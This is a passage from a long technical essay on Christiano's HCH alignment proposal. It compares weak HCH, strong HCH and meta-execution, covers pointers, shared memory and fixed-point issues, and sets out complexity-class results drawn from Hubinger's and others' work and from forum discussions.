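This problem is separate from the fixed-point problem. Steiner assumes a finite tree that halts, so all solutions agree and HCH has a definite answer. But that answer may reflect H's psychological weak spots more than her reasoning, and it may depend on details of her starting state that nobody thought important.

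Copying one person makes this worse. In the comments, Steiner calls HCH a psychological "monoculture". After a group of different people abandons a framing, the next person is likely to start from a different one, whereas the next copy in HCH starts from the same mind in the same mood and may well choose the same framing again. Voting doesn't help much. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, a majority of them is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies share the premise that decides the answer, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

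Steiner concludes that HCH is "highly subject to philosophical luck". If H is in an unproductive frame of mind when she is copied, every copy inherits it. Each copy has about two weeks in Steiner's version, which is rarely long enough for a person to rethink her philosophy. If H knows about the danger and asks her copies for arguments that might change her mind, she will receive the arguments that the copies keep passing along, which needn't be the true ones.

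A commenter replied that people doing research without any machine run the same risk. The commenter argued that a reliable, amplified imitation of us should find any solution we could plausibly find, and that if the imitation is bound to end up in a strange attractor, so are we. Steiner accepted that a person's normal progress through life may have attractors. But he thought HCH was more at risk because all its members are copies of one person, because they pass far less information to each other than a person passes to her future self, and because each copy has to produce something that counts as an answer.

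The commenter didn't think the last point was a real constraint, since H can ask for "the most useful thoughts" after a given number of rounds and use the reply as notes to continue from. To address the monoculture, the commenter suggested copying a whole community, such as everyone who works on AI safety, and letting the copies post on a forum.

The comparison with ordinary research is a good defence of HCH as a method, because any method that uses humans has human weaknesses, but it is a weaker defence of HCH as a definition. When a research community drifts into a bad framing, nobody claims that its current opinion defines enlightened judgment. The proposed fix, a forum of many people, also changes H again.

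### Can H simply be an input?

A natural reply to this list is that H is an input to the definition. A computer is well defined even though its output depends on the program it runs. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* takes this approach. It represents the "true human" as a function H that takes a string of text and returns a probability distribution over strings. For HCH, the input string would have to include any replies the human has already read. Given such a function and a rule for ending the tree, the rest of the definition is purely mathematical.

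This defence works, but only the procedure for turning a human into a table of answers is then precise. The analogy with programs is also weaker than it looks. A program is a finite text that anyone can copy exactly, but nobody has the function H for any actual person, and pointing at the person doesn't fully determine it. If she sometimes writes "yes" and sometimes "no", the probabilities depend on which minor conditions we allow to vary, such as street noise or how well she slept.

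Some of this dependence is harmless. Ann's HCH should differ from Ben's wherever their values differ. But Ann's HCH may also differ depending on whether she is copied before or after lunch. This is more awkward, because most people would expect enlightened judgment not to depend on whether someone has eaten.

A defender could hope that these differences disappear with enough thought. Zhu's FAQ suggests that careful truth-seekers, who know they have biases and look for ways to remove them, tend to reach similar conclusions in the limit. It also illustrates how patience might replace talent. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that at each step down, to 160, 140 and then 120, a person needs 100 years to make the progress that the person above makes in one. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need

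2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The calculation assumes that the slower thinker always succeeds eventually, which a sceptic would dispute. Even if it is right, it concerns a theorem, where a proof exists and anyone can check it, and there is no such check on the choice between a clinic and a concert hall. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano hopes that humans will eventually converge to "good enough answers", and two good enough answers can be different. Zhu likewise tells readers not to expect an amplified assistant to reach the conclusions they would have reached themselves.

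Where answers converge, a defender can use the agreement to remove the dependence on incidental details such as lunch. The defender could run HCH for Ann on a hundred different days, in several rooms and with several sensible sets of instructions, and count an answer as Ann's enlightened judgment only if every version gives it. Ann's verdict on a mathematical proof would probably pass this test. Her verdict on the bequest might pass too, if she has firm views about clinics. But someone would first have to decide which days, rooms and instructions count as sensible.

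## What may the copies pass to one another in the weak, strong and meta versions?

Fixing H, her room and her instructions still leaves open what she can send to her copies. Christiano's original definition mentions only questions and answers. His follow-up post, *Strong HCH*, also lets H continue a conversation with a copy she has already consulted and include pointers to other copies in her messages. People now call the original version weak HCH and the extended version strong HCH. Both additions address limits of plain text, because a question may be too long for one person to read, and what a copy has learned is lost when she disappears. They also change F, because they change what H can do while she works.

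### One question, one answer

In weak HCH, H sends a copy one question in plain text, the copy sends back one answer in plain text, and then the copy is gone. The copy knows only what H knew at the moment of copying and what is in the question. To ask something else, H must start a new copy, who knows nothing about the first.

This is less restrictive than it sounds, because H can pass on notes. Ought points out that a sequence of workers can think, sketch and revise for a very long time if each has time to read and write the notes. Zhu's FAQ further argues that if weak HCH can emulate one person who thinks for a long time, it can emulate a team, then a team of teams, and eventually the intellectual work of an economy as large as that of the US. The argument assumes that whatever one member needs from another fits into notes that a fresh copy can absorb.

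This assumption fails for a long book. Suppose H has 15 minutes per question, and someone gives her a novel of 200,000 words and asks why a character, Anna, leaves Lisbon. At 250 words a minute, H can read 3,750 words, less than 2% of the novel. She would like to divide it among 54 copies, but under weak HCH she has to put the text itself into her questions, and she doesn't have time to look through 200,000 words, let alone copy them out. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, a list that nobody could even communicate to the first worker.

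Whether weak HCH fails here depends on details that its definition leaves out. In Christiano's earlier essay, messages are files of up to a gigabyte and H can write programs. The novel takes up about a megabyte, so H could run a program that cuts the file into 54 pieces and sends them out unread. Or the novel could be on H's desk when she is copied, and she could ask "What happens on pages 1 to 11?" Both arrangements partly replace pointers. But the file still has a maximum size, and a novel on the desk is part of H's surroundings, so every new book would require a new F.

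### Pointers to data

Ought adds pointers by nesting one message inside another. H puts brackets around part of her question, and the copy who receives it sees a label such as #1 in place of that part. The copy can open the label to read the text behind it, or include the label in her own questions without opening it. The text behind a label can contain more labels, so a copy who reads only a few lines at a time can receive a question of any size.

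In Ought's example, a book becomes a list in which each entry contains a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. If each entry is instead one page of a novel, H's question might be "Why does Anna leave Lisbon in the book with first page #1 and remaining pages #2?" She can read the first page, note anything relevant, and ask a copy to continue from #2 with that note. A 600-page novel would take a chain of 600 people. H could also ask a copy to split the list in half, ask one copy about each half, and combine their replies. Ten rounds of halving are enough to reach single pages, and no copy has to read more than a page or a pair of short replies.

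With pointers, the earlier results' assumption that there are finitely many possible messages also no longer holds. Ought wants to limit the visible part of any page to a fixed size, so that H's behaviour can still be treated as a finite policy. But people can combine labels into infinitely many questions, and the machine's table T needs a row for each.

With an infinite table, there may be no solution, as in the earlier example where H asks for the next number in an endless list and adds one to the reply. Pointers let her do this in short messages by writing "one more than #1", where #1 is the copy's reply. Random answers don't help, because every reply would have to contain an endless series of others. Brouwer's theorem no longer applies, since T is not a finite list of numbers. A budget for the whole tree would rule this case out. The proof that well-founded queries have exactly one solution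 still works, because it doesn't depend on the number of possible messages.

### Asking the same copy again

Suppose a copy reads chapter 9 and reports, "She leaves because of the letter." H now wants to know who wrote the letter. In weak HCH, H has to send the chapter to a new copy, who reads it all again.

Ought calls the remedy "internal dialog" and credits it to *Strong HCH*. H first creates a copy who has received no messages, and gets a pointer to her, @1. H sends the question about chapter 9 to @1 and receives the answer along with a second pointer, @2, to the copy as she is after answering. H can then use @2 to ask who wrote the letter, and the copy will remember the chapter. @1 still leads to the copy who has read nothing. H can write to either version as often as she likes, and no conversation affects any other.

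This requires a larger table, because the machine's reply now depends on the copy's whole conversation so far. T needs a row for each possible conversation as well as each opening question. The condition is still T = F(T), which now means that the machine must reply as H would at every point in every conversation.

In the earlier airport example, separate random draws could produce a café on the wrong road. Follow-up questions help because a copy who has just recommended the coastal route remembers doing so and will suggest a café on the coast. But they don't settle whether H gets a fresh draw each time she sends the same question to @1. Ought suggests saving H's response to each input and reusing it to avoid repeated work, which would rule out fresh draws.

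Strong HCH also leaves unclear how long H has to think. If each message gives a copy another 15 minutes, a copy who answers 100 messages works for 25 hours, whereas nobody in weak HCH works for more than 15 minutes. Allowing 15 minutes per question therefore doesn't limit how much experience a copy can build up, and strong HCH needs a separate rule for that.

Experiments with real people can't follow the strong version exactly because, as Ought notes, nobody can store a person's state and return to it several times. Ought again substitutes a relay of workers, each of whom continues from the written notes. The hundredth worker to read someone else's notes on chapter 9 may answer differently from a person who had spent 25 hours on the chapter herself.

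### Does H still have anything to manage?

A reader of Christiano's work on training raised an objection to letting H consult the same copy repeatedly. In his training plan, H works with an AI assistant from the previous round, and after enough rounds this assistant is more capable than she is. If she can return to the same assistant as often as she likes, she may gain nothing by dividing the question up, because she can just tell the assistant to keep going until it has finished. The reader concluded that the plan would then depend on an assistant that thinks for a long time and oversees a successor that thinks for less, rather than on people splitting problems into parts (factored cognition). The reader wrote that this might also work, and that one could tell H not to do it, but that the added feature then trades security for capability instead of simply improving the scheme.

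The objection has to change for HCH, because HCH has no earlier round. The copy H consults is also H, with the same machine. If H hands the novel to a copy and just says "keep going", that copy may do the same with a copy of her own. This is the same problem as with Hugh, who passes every question on, except that the conversations are now longer. So strong HCH still needs an H who does some of the work.

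A milder version of the objection does apply. H could tell one copy to read the novel herself and then send it to her in 54 sections, one at a time. If the copy obeys, the tree contains only two people, and its answer is what one person thinks after a little more than 13 hours of reading. That answer is definite, but H only sends the sections, so the tree amounts to one person with more time. The definition of strong HCH allows H to divide a problem among many people or give it to one, so which happens depends on H's habits.

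### Introducing copies to each other

Messages can contain pointers to copies as well as to data. Suppose a copy reading chapter 20 finds a mention of the letter. H can send her a pointer to the copy who read chapter 9, and the two can discuss it without H relaying each message. Copies on separate branches, who never learned about each other in the earlier tree of lemmas, can now talk if someone gives one of them a pointer to the other.

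When the reader of chapter 20 questions the reader of chapter 9, she gets back a pointer to a later version of that copy, who remembers their conversation. H's own pointer still leads to the earlier version, who doesn't remember it. Programmers call data "functional" when every operation produces a new version and leaves the old one unchanged. Ought chose this design because it makes H's job easy to describe: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a copy could alter a distant part of the tree without going through the person who consulted her, it would be less clear what she should do.

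Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* defines strong HCH differently. It lets the copies communicate directly and also read and write to a shared external memory. Zhu uses this memory to explain how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. Their knowledge would accumulate in the memory, and they would work on it like ants in a colony. He says he is still somewhat confused about the details. Christiano endorsed the FAQ, so this version can't be dismissed as an outsider's mistake.

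Shared memory makes the answer depend on the order in which the copies work. Suppose two copies reading the novel both fill in the notebook entry "Who wrote the letter?" One writes "her father", the other overwrites it with "her husband", and a third copy then reads the entry. If the first two had finished in the opposite order, the third would have read "her father". To determine HCH's answer, we therefore have to specify a schedule for the whole tree, in addition to H, her question and her time. The functional version doesn't need a schedule, because no copy can change what another has already received.

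Another of Ought's ideas, a pointer that nobody can copy, could give a shared notebook a definite order, though Ought proposes it for contact with the outside world, such as a conversation with a user. H loses the pointer when she passes it on. Sending a message through it also uses it up, but the reply comes with a replacement. If the notebook were behind such a pointer, only one person at a time could write in it. The readers of the novel would have to take turns, and H would now have to decide who goes first.

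### Pages that people can change

The rest of Ought's taxonomy concerns a copy's workspace, the page on which she works. In the simplest version, the workspace is a list of what she has asked and learned, and she can only add to it. Ought also considers workspaces that consist of free text, an outline, named boxes whose contents she can replace, or a complete virtual computer.

Replacing text keeps a page short. For the novel, H could have a box for Anna's motive, write "love" in it after chapter 3, and replace that with "the letter" after chapter 9. A person who made both entries remembers the first, but a different worker who continues from the page sees only "the letter" and can't tell that anyone suspected love. Ought recognises that edits make a relay of workers less like one person. It suggests giving H the full 15 minutes to make a single change to a page, instead of trying to imitate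 a person who takes many steps in that time. This is a different job for H, so it has a different F.

In all the versions so far, a reply is final. A copy who misreads chapter 9 passes her mistake up the tree, and nobody can correct it at its source. Ought therefore considers pages that persist after the reply. Each page begins with an empty answer, and workers keep returning to it, each making a small improvement or passing if she sees none. If someone corrects the answer about chapter 9, the system marks the page above it as "stale", which means another worker should look at it again. Changing a question also marks the page below it as stale.

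Corrections like these are useful, but they make it harder to say what HCH's answer is. There is no last step, so the natural choice is the answer on the pages once they stop changing, but they may never stop. An H who replaces "love" with "money" and "money" with "love" will keep changing the entry forever.

Even if the pages do settle, the result can depend on which page H edits first. Suppose the answer on the main page is that Anna leaves for love, and the answer on the page for chapter 9 is that she leaves for money. Each page also shows the other's answer, and H always changes the page in front of her to match the other one. Both pages then end up with "money" if she starts with the main page, and with "love" if she starts with the chapter page. Ought points out that H sees only one page, so an algorithm has to choose which page comes next. Ought thinks that going through all the pages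 repeatedly may be good enough if only eventual quality matters, but in this example the answer would still depend on where the algorithm starts.

### Inspecting the whole computation

Some mistakes aren't visible on any single page. Suppose the novel has two characters called Anna, a grandmother and her granddaughter. The copy for chapter 3 reports that Anna is in love, the copy for chapter 9 reports that Anna receives a letter, and both are right. The copy who combines their reports concludes that one woman left for both reasons, even though no copy has done anything that looks wrong given what she can see.

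Ought's remedy is a command that turns the entire tree of pages into a data structure that H can explore through pointers. She can then ask copies to check whether "Anna" means the same person throughout. Ought doubts that this would be easy, because finding a mistake in an enormous computation is itself a large problem that people must solve in small pieces. The copies may therefore need to be good at such problems before inspection can help them improve.

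Inspection can also include the pages above H's own. A copy who doesn't know whether to report a distance in miles or kilometres could look up what her answer is for. This has the same effect on HCH's answers as passing down the stack of earlier questions. If H can also see how a copy reached an answer, the table T has to contain more than answers, because answers alone no longer determine what H does next. She may accept "the letter" from a copy who read the chapter and reject it from one who guessed.

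### Meta-execution

In strong HCH, H looks at the question and decides for herself what to do next. She might open a pointer, consult a copy or write an answer. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's proposals, gives each of these decisions to a tree of copies. For the novel, it would work like this:

1. The question "Why does Anna leave Lisbon in the book #1?" arrives, but nobody reads it yet. The system puts it behind a pointer, #2, and writes a new question: "What should an agent do after receiving #2?"
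2. A copy of H receives the new question. If she opens #2, she sees something like "the question that starts with word #3 and continues with words #4". If she opens #3, she sees only the word's first letter and a pointer to the remaining letters.
3. She asks other copies about it, for example "Does #2 ask for a reason?" or "Which person is #2 about?" They can open a few pointers themselves or consult further copies.
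4. Eventually she replies with an action, such as asking a copy to find the chapter where that person leaves that city.
5. The system works out exactly what the action is. If necessary, it asks for the first character of the message, then the next, and it can break each of these questions down until the only possible answers are "yes" and "no".
6. The system carries out the action. The sub-question about the chapter arrives at a new point in the outer tree, where a new inner tree decides what to do with it.

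If M(H) is a scheme in which H makes the decisions, meta-execution is M(M(H)), in which M(H) makes the decisions. H still makes every basic decision, but these are now decisions about how to make each decision in the outer tree. This takes far more work. If the outer tree needs 500 decisions and each of those needs an inner tree of 200, H makes 100,000 decisions.

The same H can have a different policy under meta-execution. If D(v) is what H does when she reads a page v, and E(v) is what the inner tree decides when asked what an agent should do about v, the construction doesn't guarantee that D(v) = E(v). If the question is a joke, H would probably notice at once from its tone, but copies who each see a word or two will notice only if one of them thinks to ask about tone. Or suppose H would recognise a novel she read years ago from its opening paragraph. If no copy sees the whole paragraph,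 they might all fail to recognise it.

The difference can also be useful. If reading a whole message would make H malfunction, as Ought puts it, the copies may be able to analyse it safely in pieces. A brainwashing text or a very sad letter might have little effect on people who each see only one phrase. E(v) can also differ from D(v) even if a single copy sees the whole question, because the wording of the new question matters. For example, someone who tends to answer rude questions rudely may still advise "an agent" to stay polite.

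How much the two differ depends on how finely the system divides the question. If each label hides one letter, the copies might never get much sense of the whole, whereas the first copy to open a label that hides a page reads almost what H would have read. Ought gives letters as an example of what the labels might hide, but the general idea of meta-execution doesn't fix the size of the pieces or the number of levels. A further tree could make the inner tree's decisions, which would give M(M(M(H))).

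The first copy in the inner tree sees the same words whatever the hidden question is, so if H is deterministic and the page shows nothing else, she always makes the same first move. Different questions can lead to different actions only after a copy opens a pointer. Ought sees this as an advantage, because the system can save a decision that doesn't depend on the hidden text and reuse it for other tasks.

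Readers have found this extra layer hard to understand. In *What does "meta-execution without indirection" look like?*, Donovan starts from Christiano's formula that meta-execution is HCH plus "annotated functional programming" (the method of nested messages) plus a level of indirection, and asks what the indirection adds. He guesses that without it, the tree would start with the actual question instead of "what should the agent do next". He also asks whether the indirection mainly makes the system more secure, meaning that fewer inputs can make it go wrong, while the rest of the scheme mainly makes it more capable. Ought's description supports his guess about the starting question, and its remark about malfunctions supports much of his suggestion about security and capability.

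An inner tree can fail to halt, just as an outer one can. If the copies keep asking one another what an agent should do with #2, the node never acts, even if H would have known what to do on reading the question. The earlier proof guarantees exactly one solution only if the queries in both trees are well founded. Step 5 has a smaller problem. If a reply that should be "yes" or "no" is neither, the system is supposed to ask again, but a deterministic copy in the same state will give the same reply, so the system has to change the question or add some randomness.

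### Which version does "HCH" mean?

People who discuss HCH have disagreed about which version the name refers to and about what the weak version is. In a forum thread comparing recursive approaches to alignment, one participant described weak HCH as linear recursion, in which each person consults just one other. This puzzled the person who had started the thread, because the comments under Christiano's original post mention a "branching factor", and Vaniver's example has Hugh ask about lemmas A, B and C separately. The participant first replied that those comments must be about strong HCH, because people almost always meant the strong version when they wrote "HCH".

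The questioner then asked how a version without branching could handle an ordinary question such as "Should I get laser eye surgery?", where it seems natural to ask separately about the risks, the cost and the benefits. The questioner also noted that Zhu's FAQ describes weak HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. After rereading the FAQ and *Strong HCH*, the participant agreed that both versions branch and corrected the original answer.

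The correction is right. Nothing in Christiano's description limits Hugh to one question, although a Hugh who consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another, does sound like a chain. His guess about general relativity is further evidence, because he accepted a tree with ten queries per person and then added "at least if we strengthen the model by allowing pointers". If pointers are an addition to the model, the model without them already has ten branches.

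It is harder to say which version people mean by default. According to the FAQ, most people think "HCH" means weak HCH, but Christiano now means strong HCH whenever he uses the name. The participant in the thread agreed about Christiano's usage but thought that hardly anyone talked about the weak version. Yet Christiano treats the weak version as the starting point in his remark about pointers, which he made in the discussion of the 2018 republication. That is natural in a comment on a post that defines the weak version, but it means readers can't rely on his usage to tell which version a given claim is about.

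The same thread shows similar uncertainty about meta-execution. The participant first called it a component of other approaches rather than an approach itself. The questioner replied that Christiano's formula makes meta-execution sound like a complete scheme that already includes strong HCH. The participant accepted this and explained that the description had been about the nested messages and the level of indirection. When another reader asked for help with meta-execution, the participant was unsure how relevant it still was because they had not seen much recent discussion of it.

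## Do the versions differ in what they can compute?

Which version "HCH" refers to matters only if the versions can give different answers. One way to prove that they can is to compare the hardest problems each version could solve. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this method by replacing the human judge of a debate with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Evan Hubinger applied the method to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020).

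Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Four classes matter here:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps or 2 to the power n².
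- R contains those that an algorithm can solve at all, provided that it always halts.

Each class contains the ones before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents P as the formal criterion for what a computer can feasibly solve, and notes that P provably differs from EXP. PSPACE lies between them, so it must differ from at least one, but nobody has proved which. R is larger than EXP, because some solvable problems take more than exponential time.

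### What it means to access a class

Hubinger considers a model M that learns to imitate H while H can consult M. The training penalty for a question is the negative logarithm of the probability that M assigns to H's answer. This penalty is zero for every question only if M always answers as H would with M's help, so an optimal M solves T = F(T).

A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which every optimal M solves the problem. H must work in polynomial time, but a consultation takes her only the time to write the question and read the reply. M can be as powerful as necessary. H doesn't have to be able to check M's answer, as long as the answer is correct whenever M is optimal.

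The word "every" means the definition already allows for several solutions. These may disagree about other questions, but they must all be right about the problem itself. Just passing the question on therefore doesn't count as a strategy for H, because optimal models can disagree about the answer. Aaronson and Watrous use a similar rule for time loops with several consistent histories.

The definition also lets H's strategy depend on the problem, so it describes what HCH could do with a suitable H, which Hugh may not be.

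### One cell at a time

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In that proof, H receives a complete description of a computer's memory, works out the next step and asks M about the result, much as in Christiano's method for long computations. This works only if the whole memory fits in a message of polynomial length.

A commenter pointed out that H doesn't need to see the whole memory and sketched a simpler proof that reaches EXP. Hubinger agreed and published his own full proof in a follow-up on 22 July 2020.

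The simpler proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a tape divided into cells. A head reads one cell at a time, may change its contents, and moves left or right according to fixed rules. H asks questions of the form "What is in cell c at time t?", and the answer also includes whether the head is at that cell and what state the machine is in.

For example, a small machine adds one to a binary number. Its head starts on the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 01, which is one in binary, into 10, which is two, in two steps:

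| Time | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blank | 0 | 1, head here |
| 1 | Blank | 0, head here | 0 |
| 2 | Blank | 1, head here, stopped | 0 |

Suppose H receives the question "What is in cell 1 at time 2?" The head moves at most one cell per step, so she needs to know only about that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier.

1. H asks three copies what is in cells 0, 1 and 2 at time 1.
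2. The copy with cell 1 asks what was in cells 0, 1 and 2 at time 0. The copies who receive these questions read the answers from the input: a blank, a 0, and a 1 with the head on it.
3. Since the head is on a 1, it will move left. The copy reports that at time 1, cell 1 contains 0 and the head is there.
4. The copies with cells 0 and 2 ask about their own neighbouring cells in the same way, and report a blank and a 0.
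5. H now knows that the head is on a 0 in cell 1, so it will write 1 and stop. She answers "1, head here, stopped".

Every question about time t leads only to questions about time t − 1, and the human answers questions about time 0 without help. The queries are therefore well founded, with t as the rank, so these rows have exactly one solution.

The same method works for a machine that runs for an exponential number of steps, because the time can be written as a short number even when the computation is long. If a machine takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the final time has only 31 digits. Suppose the machine writes its answer in cell 1 and then changes nothing. H can work out an upper limit on the running time, ask what is in cell 1 at that time, and repeat the answer, so weak HCH accesses EXP.

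Almost all the work in the tree is wasted on repeated questions. A question about time 20 leads to about 3.5 billion copies at the bottom, even though the whole tree contains at most 441 different questions.

### Why pointers lead to R

If a machine runs for much longer than exponential time, even the number giving the time is too long to fit in a message. With pointers, H can return to the first method, passing on the machine's whole memory, because she no longer has to read or copy it.

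In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, H describes the tape by giving the symbol under the head, a pointer to everything on its left and a pointer to everything on its right. Opening a pointer reveals one symbol and a pointer to the rest. In the first question for the adding machine, the head is on 1, with #1 to its left and #2 to its right. H opens #1 and finds a 0 followed by #3. The machine will change the 1 to 0 and move left, so she creates a new pointer, #4, to a 0 followed by #2. She then asks M about the tape with the head on 0, #3 to its left and #4 to its right. Apart from copying out the original problem, H does the same small amount of work at each step, however long the tape is.

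If the machine halts after k steps, so does the chain of copies. The rank of a question is the number of steps remaining. H doesn't need to know this number, and she may have no way to work it out. This argument works for every machine that always halts, so strong HCH accesses R.

The proof uses only pointers to text, and H never returns to an earlier copy.

Hubinger doesn't consider meta-execution, but a suitable H could carry out his proof there too. When asked what an agent should do with a hidden description of the tape, H opens the few pointers she needs and replies with the next question to ask. Meta-execution and strong HCH therefore both access R, though the same H may give different answers under the two.

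### How budgets change the class

Hubinger notes that his results are only lower bounds, so a scheme may solve harder problems too. He also sets no limit on calls or depth. The following argument for such limits is not in his post but uses only standard ideas about running a tree on a computer. It assumes that H is deterministic, and that one fixed polynomial in the length of the original question limits both her working time and the length of every message.

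If the whole tree may contain only polynomially many calls, weak HCH run as a procedure solves exactly the problems in P. A computer can simulate each call in polynomial time, so it can also simulate the whole tree in polynomial time. Conversely, H can solve any problem in P without making a call.

A fixed number of levels also gives P. With ten levels and n calls per copy, the tree has at most about n⁹ copies at the bottom, which is still polynomial, so this kind of tree stays within P. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity.

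If the depth may grow as a polynomial in n, the class becomes PSPACE. Suppose H wants to count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a problem that Irving and colleagues use to illustrate PSPACE. She can split the range in half, ask for the number of primes in each half and add the two replies. After 100 levels, each copy has a single number to test. There are about 10³⁰ copies at the bottom, but a computer can work through one branch at a time and keep notes only on the copies along that branch. This takes a long time but little memory, as it does for any tree of polynomial depth.

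In the other direction, Irving and colleagues show that every PSPACE problem can take the form of a game with polynomially many moves. H can find the winner by asking about the position after each possible move, with each level of recursion covering one move. If there are too many possible moves to ask about individually, she can divide them among her copies. Amplification, Christiano's training method based on HCH, therefore corresponds to recursion of polynomial depth in their paper.

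Two schemes can solve the same class of problems and still need very different amounts of human work. In a debate about the number of primes in a range, one debater gives a total, the other points to the half of the range where the count is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which is the only one the judge tests. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a slightly larger class than PSPACE. For problems of length n, the judge only has to inspect a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of n.

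With unlimited depth but short messages, weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP. The method with cells and times already solves all of them. Weak HCH can't solve anything harder, because a computer can fill in its whole table of answers in exponential time. If a message has at most m binary digits, there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. The computer fills in the table in rounds, as in the construction of the least fixed point. Every round except the last completes at least one row, so there are at most exponentially many rounds, each taking at most exponential time.

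Strong HCH has no advantage if the whole tree is limited to polynomially many calls. The copies then have time to create and open only polynomially many pointers, so a computer can still simulate the tree in polynomial time. Without that limit, strong HCH can decide exactly the problems in R, because any tree that always halts is an algorithm that always halts.

### Why the equation needs a separate argument

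All of these upper bounds come from running the tree. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly argues that checking an amplification transcript is decidable, because the transcript is a finite tree of sub-questions and a program that replays it always halts. But a solution of T = F(T) may have no finite transcript. In the earlier search for a factor of 9, for example, the equation has one solution but the tree never ends.

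If every tree halts, the two readings agree and the same bounds apply to both. If some trees don't halt, the equation may be able to solve harder problems.

For weak HCH with short messages, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time by going through its table row by row. If a solution exists and all solutions agree about the original question, the table can therefore serve as a proof of "yes" or "no". This puts the problem in NEXP ∩ coNEXP, the class of problems where both answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Nobody knows whether this class is larger than EXP. Finding the table may be harder than checking it, so the upper bound for the procedure doesn't automatically apply here.

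For strong HCH, the equation goes beyond R. Suppose H receives a description of a running program, with its memory accessible through pointers, and wants to know how many steps remain before the program halts.

- If the program has already halted, she writes "zero".
- Otherwise, she asks M the same question about the program one step later. If the reply is a number, she puts it behind the pointer #1 and writes "one more than #1".
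- If the reply is anything else, she writes "never".

If the program halts after five steps, the only solution is five. If it runs forever, no number is a solution, for the same reason as in the earlier endless list example. So "never" is the only solution, as long as every message is finite.

This H only looks one step ahead, but her table has the correct answer to whether each program halts, which no algorithm can produce for every program. If her tree is run as a procedure, it never returns an answer for a program that runs forever. But Hubinger's definition concerns every optimal M, and the only optimal M here is right about every program. By his definition, strong HCH therefore accesses a problem outside R.

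The table collects these results.

| Version | Limit on the tree | As a procedure | As an equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Polynomially many calls in total | P | P |
| Weak | Fixed number of levels | P | P |
| Weak | Polynomial depth | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Weak | Unlimited depth, short messages | EXP | At least EXP |
| Strong | Polynomially many calls in total | P | P |
| Strong | Unlimited | R | More than R |

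### Do the classes apply to people?

People aren't polynomial-time algorithms. In the comments under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader points out that he can solve any satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten conditions, even though computer scientists believe that satisfiability in general lies outside P. But he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, whereas a person runs out of time or patience.

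Irving and colleagues anticipated this and called their complexity arguments "analogies only". Hubinger says similarly in the comments that the proofs are something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory. The reader who raised the example of satisfiability found the debate proof a better analogy than those for HCH, because debaters would narrow down a disagreement, but he doesn't expect anyone to use HCH by simulating a Turing machine.

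A later paper on debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), instead treats human judgment as an oracle. The algorithm is the set of instructions for what to ask the human, and the aim is to ask as little as possible. This suits HCH quite well, because the instructions determine nearly everything the cells in the tree do, and a real H could use her own judgment wherever the instructions call for it. The classes would then describe what the tree adds to that judgment, without assuming that the judgment itself is an algorithm.

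An oracle of this kind still has to be reliable. If each of 1,000 copies in a chain makes a mistake once in every thousand questions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%, and a single wrong cell can change a machine's result. *How to Avoid Debate* gives methods for verifying computations that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers from the oracle, but only if those wrong answers wouldn't change the result. That isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary Turing machine, so these methods don't make Hubinger's proofs robust to human error.

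A different objection is that complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow ever larger. Another commenter gives the example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The program runs in constant time, but this doesn't help anyone who hasn't found the proof yet.

The objection is especially awkward for HCH if messages have a fixed maximum size, as in Christiano's earlier essay. A program could then store the answers to all possible questions and look up any of them in a fixed amount of time. Every problem restricted to those questions is therefore in P, and the differences between the classes disappear. To restore the differences, we have to consider a series of HCHs in which the limits on message size and H's working time grow with the length of the question, although no actual person's working time grows in this way.

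The reply in the comments is that idealised results can still be a useful check. Some researchers trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would reach the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. Similarly, the proofs for HCH identify a mechanism by which many limited people could solve a problem none of them could solve alone.

Real models also won't be optimal. One commenter argues that an optimal M would solve problems outside P, and that nobody can build a machine that does this. If the arguments for a scheme's safety assume an optimal M, they don't establish the safety of anything people can build. Another commenter objects that ordinary computers solve problems outside P all the time when the inputs are small. Hubinger accepts that arguments about optimal models may not carry over to real ones, but he doesn't think this counts against a scheme. He thinks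 researchers need guarantees that also hold for models that aren't optimal.

Irving and colleagues likewise write that no practical system can achieve optimal play in a debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later point out that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps, and design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Impracticality is a weaker objection to HCH as a definition, because a well-defined policy needn't be computable.

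The proofs do show that weak and strong HCH are different mathematical objects. Some problems in R lie outside EXP, and for each of these there is a polynomial-time H whose strong HCH solves it. No polynomial-time H can solve it with weak HCH, if we run weak HCH as a procedure with short messages. The two versions may still agree for a particular H, such as one who never uses a pointer.

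## Do the trainable versions pick out the same answers?

Hubinger's proofs assume an optimal model, and no real training process produces one. Christiano defines three versions of HCH that replace the perfect machine with a system someone could build:

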